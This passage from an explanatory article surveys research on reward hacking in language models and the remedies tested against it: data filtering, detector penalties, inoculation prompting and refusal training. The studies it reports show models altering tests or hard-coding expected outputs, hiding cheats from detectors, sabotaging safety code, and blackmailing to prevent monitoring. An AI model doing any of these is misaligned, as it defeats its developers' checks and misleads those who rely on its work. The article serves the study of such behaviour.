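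Khalifa and colleagues tried something like a restart with better data. They removed the cheating examples from the data, repeated the first stage of training, and ran the same reinforcement learning again. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other measure they tested. This requires a reliable way to find the cheating examples, but developers have to use it only once.

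The alternative is to keep the model and train the bad behaviour out of it, but this is risky because some of the behaviour can remain. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved much more widely, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code. After further RLHF, the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

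Dubiński and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After they trained it further on 10,000 examples of good conversation, it seemed fine on the usual questions. But when a prompt asked for the answer as a piece of code, it gave bad answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that prompt. The rate is low, but a developer who didn't know about the insecure code probably wouldn't think to test for it. If a copy from before the cheating exists, returning to it is safer than training over the problem.

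### Penalties for detected cheating

A closer counterpart to revulsion is a deduction from the reward whenever a detector finds cheating. Khalifa and colleagues gave their model a reward of 1 for an honest solution, 0 for failing the test and 1 − p for cheating, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They compared this penalty with prompts that forbade changes to the test and with an instruction to cheat that applied only during training.

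| Measure | Cheating | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt against changing the test | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Milder prompt against changing it | below 20% | settled near 40% |
| Instruction to cheat, during training only | below 20% | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | below 20% | recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples beforehand | near zero | about 78% |

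The smallest penalty worked, which is a little surprising because a model that can solve half of the problems would average 0.5 from honest attempts and 0.75 from cheating. The training algorithm may explain this. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the higher-scoring attempts. Without a penalty, an honest solution and a cheat both score 1, so GRPO doesn't favour either. With the penalty, the honest solution scores higher, so GRPO favours it whenever both appear among the attempts at the same problem. Khalifa and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it follows from their scoring rule. It also implies that the penalty would fail on problems the model never solves, because a cheat still scores 0.75 and a failed honest attempt scores 0.

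The detector was a simple program that compared the files before and after, since every cheat in this environment changes a file. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the models cheated by writing the expected results of the visible tests into their code. The penalties reduced such cheating from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The trained aversion therefore extended to cheating that the detector could not catch, which is encouraging because the objections to revulsion depend so much on routes that nobody listed. However, the rate was still well above the 3% measured before any of this training.

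A penalty can also teach a model to hide its cheating from the detector instead of giving it up.

*IR³* (2026) proposes penalties for cases where there is no file to compare. It estimates which features of an answer earn reward legitimately and which earn it through hacking. Developers can then train on the legitimate part alone, which resembles replacing the reward model. They can also subtract the hacking part, which resembles revulsion. In another variant, the penalty rises automatically when hacking exceeds a set limit and falls once the hacking is under control.

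A study of language models playing simple grid games also shows the importance of honest attempts. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. One game was a boat race that gave points for entering arrow squares in the right direction. The larger models learned to move back and forth over one arrow for about 22 points, though completing laps would have earned about 50. They found this trick immediately and never completed a lap in training, so GRPO had no better behavior to reinforce. Prompts to explore and a bonus for varied output did not help in the games where Çağatan and Zhao tried them.

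They give the same explanation for a text version of the supervisor game that Opryshko and colleagues used, but it fits that game less well. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 points on the reward it trained on and about 25 on a hidden score that always counts the penalty, although that run stopped before training had settled. Taking the short route when unsupervised earns more training reward, so a model that discovered the safe route would gain nothing by continuing to use it. More exploration wouldn't fix this, because the penalty applies only some of the time.

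Developers can also try to train the refusal directly. Dubiński and colleagues describe a method from Azarbal and colleagues (2026) that first collects answers to prompts that discourage cheating, then trains the model as if it had given those answers to prompts that allow cheating. The model learns to behave well even when cheating is allowed. This is probably the nearest thing to revulsion in a language model, since the refusal no longer depends on a rule in the prompt.

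### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

The best-known remedy for the wider misbehaviour, *inoculation prompting*, works in the opposite way. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then leave that statement out when people use the model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced wider misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models.

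MacDiarmid and colleagues think that telling a model cheating is allowed works by breaking the link between cheating and bad conduct in general. The model learns this link from its original training text, so rewarding it for cheating also pushes it towards other bad conduct. This suggests a danger in revulsion that its early critics didn't consider. If a model regards cheating as wrong but training keeps rewarding it for cheating, its disapproval may make the bad conduct spread further. An aversion that made the model disapprove of cheating without stopping it could therefore be worse than none.

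Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on evaluations that included framing a colleague and blackmailing someone to prevent monitoring. Models trained with an inoculation prompt, which excused the cheating, also cheated but scored about the same on these evaluations as models that had never learned to. Repairing the tests so that cheating was impossible also prevented the rise in misalignment.

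They then tried to instil the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended that view when challenged. Reinforcement learning still made it misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break. A model's expressed disgust at cheating may be an equally poor guide to how later training will change it.

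Inoculation has worked less well elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models in 2026 and found no measurable benefit. They agreed in a comment that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. Anthropic notes in a blog post that longer training sometimes weakens the effect of inoculation.

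Permission to misbehave can also trigger misaligned answers later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt appeared later, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. None of these tests used reinforcement learning. Inoculation may have worked better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning because the model was trained on its own answers and written reasoning.
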